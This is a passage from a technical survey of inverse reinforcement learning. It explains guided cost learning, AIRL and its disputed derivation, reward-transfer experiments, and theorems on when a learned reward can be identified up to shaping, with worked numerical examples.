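*Importance sampling* estimates such a sum from a sample of runs. The algorithm draws the runs from any distribution q whose probabilities it can compute, and averages exp(−c(τ))/q(τ). Dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often q picks each run. If q picks the three routes equally often, each run contributes 1.104, 0.406 or 0.055, and these average to the correct 0.521. The largest value is about 20 times the smallest, so a small sample can give a bad estimate. If q picks each route with its probability under the model, every run contributes exactly 0.521.

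So the best sampler for estimating Z is the soft-optimal policy for the current cost, and reinforcement learning can train one. Earlier sample-based methods had used a fixed q, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, let q improve along with the cost:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the runs to a growing pool.
2. Estimate Z from the pool and adjust the cost network to make the demonstrations more probable.
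3. Improve the policy a little on the new cost, with a bonus for entropy, and repeat.

Each adjustment of the cost requires only a small policy update, because the importance weights correct for a policy that isn't yet optimal.

In practice, when batches were small, the method had to include demonstrations among the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise, if no sampled run resembled the demonstrations, the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without affecting the estimate of Z, and the loss could fall without limit. The method also uses two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in cost from step to step, and the other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal.

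They tested it on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's arm. One task was to put a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. A hand-written cost had produced fast, aggressive movements that cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, used the same kind of cost network with a fixed sampler.

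| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: its own policy | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column shows whether the learned cost is reusable. In the plate task, it could be used to train a policy for new slots. In the pouring task, it mostly failed at new cup positions, although the policy learned together with the cost did well there. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, but that one can still learn from the demonstrations by keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is a good result for imitation but a disappointing one for IRL, which is supposed to produce the cost.

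### A discriminator that contains the policy

Guided cost learning already resembles an adversarial method because it trains a policy to reach low cost while training a cost network to separate the demonstrations from the policy's runs. The policy was a simple linear controller, not a neural network. Finn and colleagues proved that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to guided cost learning, which is an IRL algorithm.

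It begins with the formula for the best discriminator, D = p/(p + q), where p is the density of the demonstrations and q that of the policy. An ordinary discriminator learns this ratio as a whole. But a policy with explicit action probabilities has a q that the program can calculate, so only p is unknown. The proof replaces p by the maximum entropy model:

D(τ) = p_c(τ) / (p_c(τ) + q(τ)), with p_c(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z.

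This is a small change in code. The discriminator is still a sigmoid of a raw score, but the score is now −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), where c(τ) is the network's output, log Z is a trainable constant, and log q(τ) comes from the policy. The discriminator loss stays the same.

To follow the proof, write b(τ) = ½p_c(τ) + ½q(τ), so that D = p_c/(2b) and 1 − D = q/(2b). Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

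E_demo[c] + log Z − E_policy[log q] + 2·E_mix[log b],

where E_mix averages over an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy runs. Three facts follow.

- **Training the constant estimates Z.** Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E_mix[exp(−c)/b]. This is the importance-sampling estimate, with the mixture as the sampler.
- **Training the network does IRL.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is E_demo[∇c] − E_mix[(p_c/b)·∇c]. Differentiating the maximum entropy loss, E_demo[c] + log Z, gives the same expression, provided that Z has the value above and the calculation treats the importance weights as constants.
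- **Training the policy does entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.** The policy minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which equals E_policy[c] + E_policy[log q] + log Z. The middle term is minus the entropy of q, and log Z is a constant for the policy, so what remains is cost minus entropy.

The proof shows that the two algorithms' updates match, but not that either algorithm converges. D is optimal when p_c equals p, whatever the policy is. If training succeeds, D ends at 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but the cost network inside it isn't constant, because it exactly balances the log q term. GAIL's discriminator has no separate cost network, so its cost stays implicit, and Finn and colleagues note that GAIL discards the discriminator.

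### From whole runs to single steps

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) first tested this discriminator, using it as a baseline for AIRL. It did badly. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, it scored −10.6, compared with −11.5 for a random policy and 141.1 for the demonstrator. It learned something on Ant, a walking task, where it scored 460.6, but GAIL scored 1,358.7 from the same 50 demonstrations.

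Fu and colleagues blame the use of whole runs. A discriminator that classifies whole runs gets only 50 positive examples from 50 demonstrations, and it memorises them. The estimates are also very noisy, because log q(τ) is a sum over all the steps. If the estimated log-probability is too high by 0.05 per step, it's too high by 5 after 100 steps, and the importance weight is wrong by a factor of about 150. Guided cost learning had worked with whole runs on a real robot, but according to Gleave and Toyer it relied on special measures: demonstrations mixed into the sampler, the two penalties, and a cost network shaped for goal-reaching tasks.

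AIRL therefore discriminates between single steps, as GAIL does. For a state-action pair, the best discriminator is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). If the policy and the demonstrator visit a state equally often, the state's frequency cancels, and what remains is π_E(a|s)/(π_E(a|s) + π(a|s)), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The second term in the denominator is known, so the network f only has to represent the demonstrator's part:

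D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Then D/(1 − D) = exp f/π, and the reward that AIRL pays the policy is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Averaged over the policy's own runs, −log π is the policy's entropy. So the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus, which is the single-step version of "cost minus entropy". When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5, so exp f = π_E and

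f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).

The problem with one state and two actions shows the difference from GAIL. The demonstrator goes left 80% of the time. For each of three policies, the table gives the best discriminator's raw score and the value of f obtained by adding log π to that score.

| Policy goes left | Raw score, left | Raw score, right | f, left | f, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
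| 95% | −0.17 | 1.39 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

The raw score changes with the policy and falls to zero at equilibrium, but f stays at log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right throughout. Because this gap of 1.39 remains, a new policy that maximises f plus entropy will go left 80% of the time.

With several states, f stays this constant only if the policy also visits the same states as the demonstrator. Otherwise, as Arenz and Neumann show, the best f is log π_E(a|s) plus a correction, log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)), which is positive in states that the policy visits less often than the demonstrator does. The correction disappears as the policy's state distribution approaches the demonstrator's.

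### What the action probabilities mean as a reward

A list of the demonstrator's log-probabilities may look like an odd thing to call a reward. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, it has a standard meaning. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s, including the entropy bonuses to come. A soft-optimal demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). Dividing by the total gives

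π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions. Therefore f = Q − V. This difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the demonstrator gets from that state on average. In the example, suppose that Q is 2 for left and 0.61 for right. The average under the demonstrator's 80/20 choice is 1.72, the entropy of that choice adds 0.50, and V comes to 2.22. The advantages are then −0.22 and −1.61, which are the two values of f.

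The advantage is a valid reward for the original environment, since it leads to the demonstrator's policy, but it depends on where each action leads. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S, A and B. In S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and from either the agent returns to S. Returning from A gives a reward of 1 and returning from B gives −1, so the agent should always choose a. The best policy stays the same if the rewards come one step earlier, so that choosing a in S gives 1, choosing b gives −1, and returning gives 0. But suppose the environment changes so that a leads to B and b leads to A. Under the original reward, the agent should switch to b. Under the altered reward, it keeps choosing a and going to B, which earns −1 per round under the original reward.

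The altered reward differs from the original by potential shaping, so we cannot distinguish the two from behaviour in the original environment, however much we observe. The single-step f(s, a) has the same weakness because it also credits the action.

### Separating the reward from the value

AIRL's remedy is to build f from two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The design copies the structure of the advantage. If the reward r depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, then Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′), and the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The network g is there to represent the reward, and h the value of each state. Under further conditions on the dynamics, g equals the true reward up to a constant and h equals V up to a constant. If the dynamics are random, f is only an estimate of the advantage from a single sampled next state.

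A kart is at a fork where no reward is due yet. The left road leads to a state with value 5 and the right road to one with value 4, and γ = 0.9. The two Q values are 4.5 and 3.6, so V is 4.84 and the advantages are −0.34 and −1.24. The demonstrator therefore goes left 71% of the time. In AIRL, g depends only on the current state, so it should be the same for both roads. The preference for left must come entirely from h(s′), the value of the state the road leads to. After training, the programmer can discard h and keep g. On a track with different roads, reinforcement learning then computes new values from g.

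The separation relies on g not taking the action as input. Fu and colleagues also tried a version with g(s, a), which could represent the advantage on its own, making h redundant.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record each state, action and next state.
2. Calculate π(a|s) for every recorded step and for every demonstrated one, and put these numbers into D.
3. Adjust the weights of g and h to raise D on the demonstrations and lower it on the policy's steps. This is ordinary logistic regression, with −log π(a|s) as a fixed offset.
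4. Improve the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D) with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Fu and colleagues used TRPO for their continuous-control tasks.

A reward network trained only against the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier ones. For example, it might assign a low reward to driving into a wall while the policy still does that, but no longer do so once the policy has stopped. A new policy trained from scratch on that reward would drive into the wall again. AIRL therefore includes samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data, though Fu and colleagues say this only partly reduces the problem. Using these older samples also departs from the formula, in which q or π is the current policy.

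### A disputed derivation

Fu and colleagues present AIRL as a way to do maximum causal entropy IRL because the gradient of its discriminator is an importance-sampled estimate of the likelihood gradient. Arenz and Neumann object that the importance weights are wrong during training. Correct weights would reflect the actual mixture of samples, half from the demonstrator and half from the policy. AIRL's weights use the policy's state frequencies together with exp f, which agrees with the demonstrator's half only once the policy has matched the demonstrator and there is nothing left to learn. Fu and colleagues' argument therefore proves that the same solution is a fixed point of both methods, but not that AIRL ever reaches it.

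Gleave and Toyer's calculation is somewhat more favorable to AIRL. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, f is the advantage for some reward, and the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. Then exp f = π, and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient, even if the demonstrator behaves quite differently from the policy. Halving a gradient doesn't change its direction, so the update would still be an IRL update. This suggests that Arenz and Neumann's requirement of a perfect match is stricter than necessary for a step in the right direction. But Gleave and Toyer add that f is not guaranteed to be an advantage for any reward during training. They regard the result as an intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof of convergence.

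The other part of the objection is that an adversarial game keeps the discriminator fixed while the policy improves. AIRL's discriminator contains the policy π, and in the entropy-regularised problem that AIRL is supposed to solve, the −log π term changes with the policy. Arenz and Neumann know of no adversarial method with this objective, so the convergence results for generative adversarial networks don't automatically apply.

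In the left-right example, the policy starts out going left half the time. If the rewards stay fixed, the best policy goes left every time, as with GAIL. If the policy instead maximises f − log π with its own changing π, the best policy is π = exp f, so it goes left exactly 80% of the time after one update.

Arenz and Neumann base a new derivation on this observation. Let π̃ be the policy against which the discriminator was last trained. They show that the average of f − log π over the runs of a new policy π is at most −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), with equality when π = π̃. A new policy that increases this average therefore reduces the reverse KL divergence from the demonstrator, however far it moves from π̃. Repeating the step leads to a stationary point of the reverse KL, where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement. They conclude that AIRL is better described as a non-adversarial method,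 and that its guarantee is stronger than those of adversarial imitation, which require small policy steps.

The new derivation seems sound and is the better justification of the two, but it assumes a perfect discriminator in every round. Arenz and Neumann acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, although adversarial proofs usually make it too. The practical difference may also be small, because a fixed and a changing log π give the same gradient for a tiny policy step, and TRPO keeps its steps small. The gradients match because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own actions is zero. The guarantee covers only the policy's behaviour, so g may not be the reward that the demonstrator had in mind.

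### Testing whether the reward transfers

Fu and colleagues tested the reward itself by learning it in one environment and then using it to train a new policy in another. They used the true reward only to produce the demonstrations and score the results.

The simplest test used small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when it used g(s), but recovered a shaped advantage when it used g(s, a). The transition probabilities were then replaced with new random ones. A policy trained on g(s) was optimal in the new problem, while one trained on g(s, a) did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper because the learned reward could be compared with the true one state by state.

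In the second test, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. The route around a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with g(s) produced a reward that consistently led new policies to the goal. GAIL's old policy and the rewards that depended on actions favoured the left route, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy scored −29.9, and the whole-run discriminator scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

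The hardest test changed the agent's body. The demonstrations showed a four-legged simulated robot, the Ant, running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a completely different gait.

| Method on the disabled Ant | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL, old policy transferred | −58.8 |
| Whole-run discriminator, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Whole-run discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
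| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| TRPO on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. With the other methods, it didn't move forwards at all. However, AIRL's score was only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward and the same kind of training.

The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because AIRL trained a new policy on the damaged body, whereas GAIL's policy got no practice with it. The result confirms, unsurprisingly, that a policy doesn't carry over to a different body. A harder test for AIRL would have retrained GAIL on the damaged robot with the old demonstrations. The whole-run discriminator is also a weak baseline, since it had already failed to learn the original task well. The experiment does show that a reward from an adversarial method can be useful after a large change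 in the dynamics. It's less clear that this would hold for a large reward network. In the continuous-control tasks, only h was a neural network, and g was a linear function, which has few ways to fit accidental features of the demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues tested whether the extra structure makes AIRL worse at plain imitation. They compared the methods on four tasks where nothing changed between training and testing, with 50 demonstrations each. The scores are means over five runs.

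| Task | Whole-run discriminator | GAIL | AIRL, g(s, a) | AIRL, g(s) | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| HalfCheetah | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

Fu et al. call the difference between GAIL and AIRL negligible. Neither method is consistently better in these results, with AIRL 9% behind GAIL on Ant and 12% ahead on HalfCheetah. The intermediate step of learning a cost function, which Ho and Ermon wanted to avoid, adds little computation in AIRL because the same loop that trains the policy also learns the reward.

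However, the version that achieved this near-parity uses g(s, a), while the version that transferred successfully uses g(s). The state-only version does slightly worse on three of the tasks and scores less than half as much on HalfCheetah. A user who wants a reward that still works when the environment changes may therefore have to accept a worse policy in the original environment.

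## When is the learned function the true reward?

AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant in its small random test problems. To find out when this is guaranteed, theorists study an ideal case in which the demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal for the true reward, the discount and the demonstrator's degree of randomness are known, and there are unlimited demonstrations. If two rewards still fit equally well, more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate them. Whether recovery is guaranteed depends on whether the reward may use the state alone, the action, or the next state, and on whether the transitions are random.

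### Why behaviour can't reveal shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policy is optimal. Take any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

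Each term cancels against one in the next bracket, and in a long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every run from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. The theorem also has a converse, which Fu and colleagues restate: if nothing is known about the dynamics, shaping is the only change to the reward that is sure to preserve the optimal policy. (Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves it.)

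Gleave and Toyer show why shaping doesn't change soft-optimal policies either. It lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the advantages and the action probabilities stay the same.

### AIRL's guarantee

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. Their first theorem shows that this holds for all dynamics if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward produces the demonstrator's policy in the training environment, and the training dynamics are *decomposable*.

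The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

The proof starts with two state-only rewards, r and r′, that have the same soft-optimal policy. Their Q values can differ only by some amount f(s) that is the same for every action in a state. Putting Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − f(s) into the equation that defines Q gives

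r′(s) = r(s) + γ·E[f(s′) | s, a] − f(s),

where E[f(s′) | s, a] is the average of f over the states that can follow. The action appears only in this middle term, so the term must have the same value for every action. If the transitions are deterministic, each action leads to a single state, and f must be equal in all the states that can follow s. At a fork, for example, f has the same value on the left road as on the right one. Decomposability extends this equality to all states, so f is a constant c, and r′ = r − (1 − γ)c.

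The same argument shows that AIRL's networks g and h recover the reward and the value up to constants if training reaches the global optimum and the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable.

The leftover constant can still matter if the agent can end a run. Suppose driving earns a true reward of 0.5 per step and a crashed kart earns nothing. If the learned reward is too low by 1, driving earns −0.5 per step, and the best policy is to crash immediately. In the theory, a finished run stays in a final state forever, and that state's reward shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But AIRL leaves the final state out of its training data, as Gleave and Toyer note, so it cannot learn a reward for that state.

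Fu and colleagues' second theorem states the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. As stated, this is too strong. The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, yet by the shaping theorem it gives the right policy under all dynamics. Their proof uses the example with states S, A and B, where the altered reward is 1 for choosing action a. That reward fails to transfer because it attaches the value of reaching A to a particular action. If it were instead 1 for arriving at A by any action, it would still give the right policy after the effects of the two actions were swapped.

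The converse does hold for rewards that depend on the state and action. Under dynamics where all the actions in a state have the same effect, a soft-optimal agent with a state-only true reward chooses among them uniformly at random. A learned reward that favoured one of them would give a different policy.

### Random transitions

Fu and colleagues state their first theorem for decomposable dynamics in general, but in the proof they claim that all states that can follow s must share one potential, which holds only for deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, only the averages of the potential have to agree, so Gleave and Toyer restrict their version of the theorem to deterministic transitions.

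A game with three rooms, A, B and C, shows that the restriction is necessary. In every room, the first button takes the agent to B, and the second takes it to A or C with equal probability. Every room can lead to all three rooms, so the dynamics are decomposable. The true reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9. Let f be 0 in A, 10 in B and 20 in C. The average of f over the next room is 10 for either button, so the learned reward is r(s) + 9 − f(s), which is 9 in A, −1 in B and −10 in C. Under both rewards, a soft-optimal demonstrator presses the second button 61% of the time in every room. But if new buttons let the agent go directly to A or to C, an agent maximizing the true reward goes to C, while one maximizing the learned reward goes to A.

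By the same equation, the correct condition for random transitions is that only constant functions have, in each state, the same average next value for every action. The state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when this holds. With n states, comparing the actions must give n − 1 independent constraints. The three-room game needs two but has only one, because every room gives the same constraint, ½f(A) + ½f(C) = f(B). Fu and colleagues' random test problems have 16 states and 4 actions, which give 48 constraints, and random draws will almost surely include the 15 independent ones needed. This may explain why AIRL found the true reward there even though the proof doesn't cover random transitions.

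Random transitions cause another difficulty for AIRL, even when the reward is unique. Suppose the kart reaches a fork on an icy road, where steering left takes it onto the left road 90% of the time and steering right does so 10% of the time. If the left road has value 5 and the right road 4, the advantages are −0.40 for steering left and −1.12 for steering right. AIRL's formula g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) gives one number for ending up on the left road, whichever way the kart steered, so it can't equal both advantages. Gleave and Toyer point out more generally that under random dynamics there may be no function of the current and next state that always equals the advantage.

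### Four rooms

Decomposability can also fail in deterministic environments. For example, an agent moves between four rooms, X1, X2, Y1 and Y2. At each step, it must move from an X room to either Y room, or from a Y room to either X room. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 in Y1 and 0 elsewhere.

X1 and X2 are linked because Y1 leads to both. Y1 and Y2 are also linked. No room leads to both an X room and a Y room, so the potential can have one value on the X rooms and another on the Y rooms, and the table uses 0 and 10.

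| Room | True reward | Potential | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Y1 | 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Y2 | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The learned reward is a function of the state alone, as AIRL requires, and it fits the demonstrations perfectly. An agent that starts in X1 and visits Y1 collects 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 over the two steps, as it does under the true reward. If it visits Y2, it collects 0 under both. A soft-optimal demonstrator in an X room therefore chooses Y1 71% of the time under either reward.

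Suppose the agent can also stay put. Under the true reward, it should go to Y1 and stay there, earning 1 per step for a discounted total of 10. Under the learned reward, the discounted total is −90 for staying in Y1 and 90 for staying in an X room. An agent trained on the learned reward would therefore stay in an X room and collect no more true reward.

The demonstrations show that Y1 is better than Y2 by 1 and that X1 and X2 are equally good. They don't show how the X rooms compare with the Y rooms, because the demonstrator alternated between the two whatever it did. Gleave and Toyer give the more familiar example of a grid on which every move goes to an adjacent square. If the squares are coloured like a checkerboard, every move goes from one colour to the other. An action for staying put makes the grid decomposable, and it would do the same for the four rooms if the demonstrator had it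 during training. Including a step counter in the state also breaks the condition, since states at step 5 are never linked to states at step 6.

It is hard to tell whether realistic environments satisfy the condition. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments do. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds for standard benchmarks, including simulated robots like those used to test AIRL.

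### Rewards that depend on the next state

The true reward is harder to identify if it may also depend on the action and the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which rewards R(s, a, s′) share a soft-optimal policy. They are the ones that differ only by potential shaping, *S′-redistribution*, or both. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible next states in any way that keeps their average the same. For a ticket that wins half the time, paying 2 for a win and 0 for a loss has the same average as paying 1 either way. Redistribution also allows any reward for impossible transitions. If the learner sees only recorded runs and not the policy itself, transitions the demonstrator could never reach can have any reward as well.

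This freedom matters only when the environment changes, since every reward in the set leads to an optimal policy in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, the average learned reward in the new environment can be any number, even though the learned reward fits the training behaviour perfectly.

For example, an action in training might lead to a left or a right room with equal probability, with a true reward of 1 either way. A learned reward of −504 for the left room and 506 for the right also averages 1. If the action leads left 60% of the time and right 40% in a new environment, the learned reward averages 0.6 × (−504) + 0.4 × 506 = −100. Other pairs of values that average 1 in training could average +100 or any other number in the new environment.

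The theorem shows that such a reward exists, not that a learning algorithm would choose it. Getting an arbitrary average from a small change in the probabilities requires huge rewards that nearly cancel. If the learned rewards had to lie between −10 and 10, the average in the new environment could range only from −0.8 to 2.8. A penalty on large rewards therefore protects somewhat against small changes, but much less against large ones, such as removing a wall, which allows a transition that no recording contains.

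The result also relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. AIRL's g(s) depends only on the current state, so redistribution can't affect it, and the two sets of theorems are consistent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on the earlier analysis and argue that simpler forms of reward hide an important part of the ambiguity. That criticism is fair if nobody knows what the true reward depends on, but a designer who knows that only the state matters can rule out this part of the ambiguity.

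### What restores a unique reward

The easiest remedy is to restrict the form of the reward, as AIRL does. This works only if the true reward has that form. If the demonstrator also cares about how much fuel each action burns, there may be no function of position and speed alone that explains the driving, and g(s) will be wrong even with unlimited data.

Another remedy is to watch the same demonstrator in several environments. Skalse and Abate report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that this reduces the ambiguity for soft-optimal demonstrators whose reward depends on the state and action. Only some differences between environments help. In the four-room building, adding a door between X1 and X2 would be enough, because X1 would then lead to both an X room and a Y room. Moving the doors between the X and Y rooms would leave the ambiguity unchanged.

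Demonstrators with different discount rates can help too, because their choices can distinguish immediate rewards from delayed ones. In the example with S, A and B, the original reward pays 1 or −1 on the return to S, and a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 chooses a 86% of the time. The demonstrator would choose a just as often if the reward were instead 0.9 for choosing a and −0.9 for choosing b, with nothing for returning. A demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would choose a 73% of the time under the delayed reward but still 86% under the immediate one, so this demonstrator's choices show which reward is correct. This doesn't help in the four rooms, where the demonstrator alternates between X and Y at any discount rate. It's also awkward in practice, because it requires two demonstrators who share a reward and whose discount rates are known.

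Comparisons may be a better source of extra data. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who sees two short clips and picks the better one, with a probability that rises with the difference in reward. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition, leaving no ambiguity from shaping. For the four rooms, a person who compares one step in Y1 with one step in X1 should prefer Y1 about 73% of the time under the true reward and almost never under the learned one, so a few dozen answers would distinguish the two rewards. The exact result depends on the person's errors following the assumed formula and on the clips being short. Comparisons of whole runs that all start in the same state leave most of the shaping ambiguity, because shaping changes all their returns equally.

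### A claim about large environments

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments nearly always identify the reward without any of these remedies. They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy. With |S| states and the identity matrix I, the condition is

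rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

They present the condition as necessary and sufficient when γ approaches 1. For large environments, they draw each row of P uniformly from all possible probability distributions. They prove that P − I then has exactly one singular value of zero, while the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this result.

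The condition is wrong, which is a separate matter from the theorem about random matrices. The four rooms satisfy the condition, since the only functions with Pf = f are constants and the rank is therefore 3, yet the reward there isn't unique. The proof writes the difference between the learned and true rewards as b = γPf − f, then sets b to zero and solves for f. Setting b to zero assumes that the learned reward is already the true one. The averaging that produces P also discards the constraints that identify the reward, which come from comparing actions.

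If each action had its own randomly drawn matrix, the correct condition would hold almost surely, so the reward would probably be unique. But the agent in such an environment can jump from any state to any other in one step, while a kart can only reach nearby positions. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to environments with obstacles, but only if the obstacles affect relatively few states.

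They conclude that AIRL's poor transfer in other researchers' tests is caused by the reinforcement learning algorithm, not AIRL itself. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only the current policy's runs, then training the new policy with one that reuses old runs, and they report significantly better transfer. This may be good practical advice, but the rank condition is no reason to rule out AIRL as a cause.

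### Using every reward that fits

Most algorithms choose one reward from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set. For each possible decision x, such as a policy to deploy, they compute the largest loss that any reward r in the set would imply, and they pick the decision for which this worst case is smallest:

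minimise over x: max over r in the set of Loss(r, x).

The user can also judge from the worst-case loss whether the data are good enough. If the loss is too high, the user needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

The framework assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is enough to identify the best behavior in the four rooms. Y1 is better than Y2 by exactly 1, so their rewards must be 1 and 0. The X rooms share some unknown reward between 0 and 1. When staying put becomes possible, going to Y1 and staying there is therefore optimal for every reward in the set. If rewards could range from −1 to 1, the best choice would be less certain. Staying in Y1 could lose up to 1 per step compared with staying in an X room, while staying in an X room could lose up to 2 per step compared with staying in Y1. Of these two choices, staying in Y1 has the smaller worst-case loss.

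In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a driver on a simulated three-lane road meets balls, squares and triangles, which the driver values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, their algorithm estimates how much more the driver likes always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The rewards that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking one of these rewards arbitrarily could double that error to 1.64. The interval includes zero, so the feedback doesn't even establish which the driver prefers. An ordinary algorithm would have returned a single number without showing this uncertainty.

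The algorithm handles only questions about the difference in value between two given policies, and only in environments with finitely many states and actions. The principle is older than the algorithm, and Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, already minimise a worst case over the rewards that might be true.

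## What must be true of the demonstrator?

The proofs about recovering the true reward assume an exactly soft-optimal demonstrator. GAIL doesn't need this assumption to copy behaviour, because it only matches an occupancy measure, and even a bad driver has one. If the human player clips the same kerb on every lap, a perfect copy clips it too. Whether the player meant to clip it matters for AIRL's reward, because a player who enjoys clipping kerbs has a different reward from one who does it by mistake.

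### Mistakes as random noise

The soft-optimal model allows only random mistakes, which become less likely as the loss in long-run value grows. If two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator takes the worse one 27% of the time. If they differ by 5, this happens 0.7% of the time. Each choice is random and independent, so a slip on one lap doesn't make the same slip more likely on the next. Gleave and Toyer point out that this gives every possible recording some probability, which is important because people often make mistakes in complex tasks. If the algorithm assumed a flawless demonstrator, a few slips could rule out every reward except one under which all actions are equally good.

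But people repeat their mistakes. Suppose the player brakes too early for a certain bend on 90% of laps. Under the soft-optimal model, we would infer that braking early is better than braking late by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and more laps would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

Limited foresight causes similar errors. A player who plans only a second ahead enters a bend too fast and crashes. An algorithm that assumes the player has full foresight infers that the player doesn't much mind crashing.

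The way people discount future rewards is another problem. The usual exponential discount, γ^t, reduces a reward's value by the same fraction for each day of delay. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research showing that hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kt after a delay t, describes people better. With k = 1 per day, 15 tomorrow is worth 7.5 today, so the person takes 10 today. If both rewards are ten days further off, the 10 is worth 0.91 and the 15 is worth 1.25, so the person prefers to wait for the 15. No single γ produces this reversal, so an algorithm that assumes exponential discounting has to explain it with a reward that changes over time.

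Researchers have built IRL algorithms that account for some of these biases, including short foresight and hyperbolic discounting, but the programmer still has to know in advance which biases to include.

### One behaviour, many explanations

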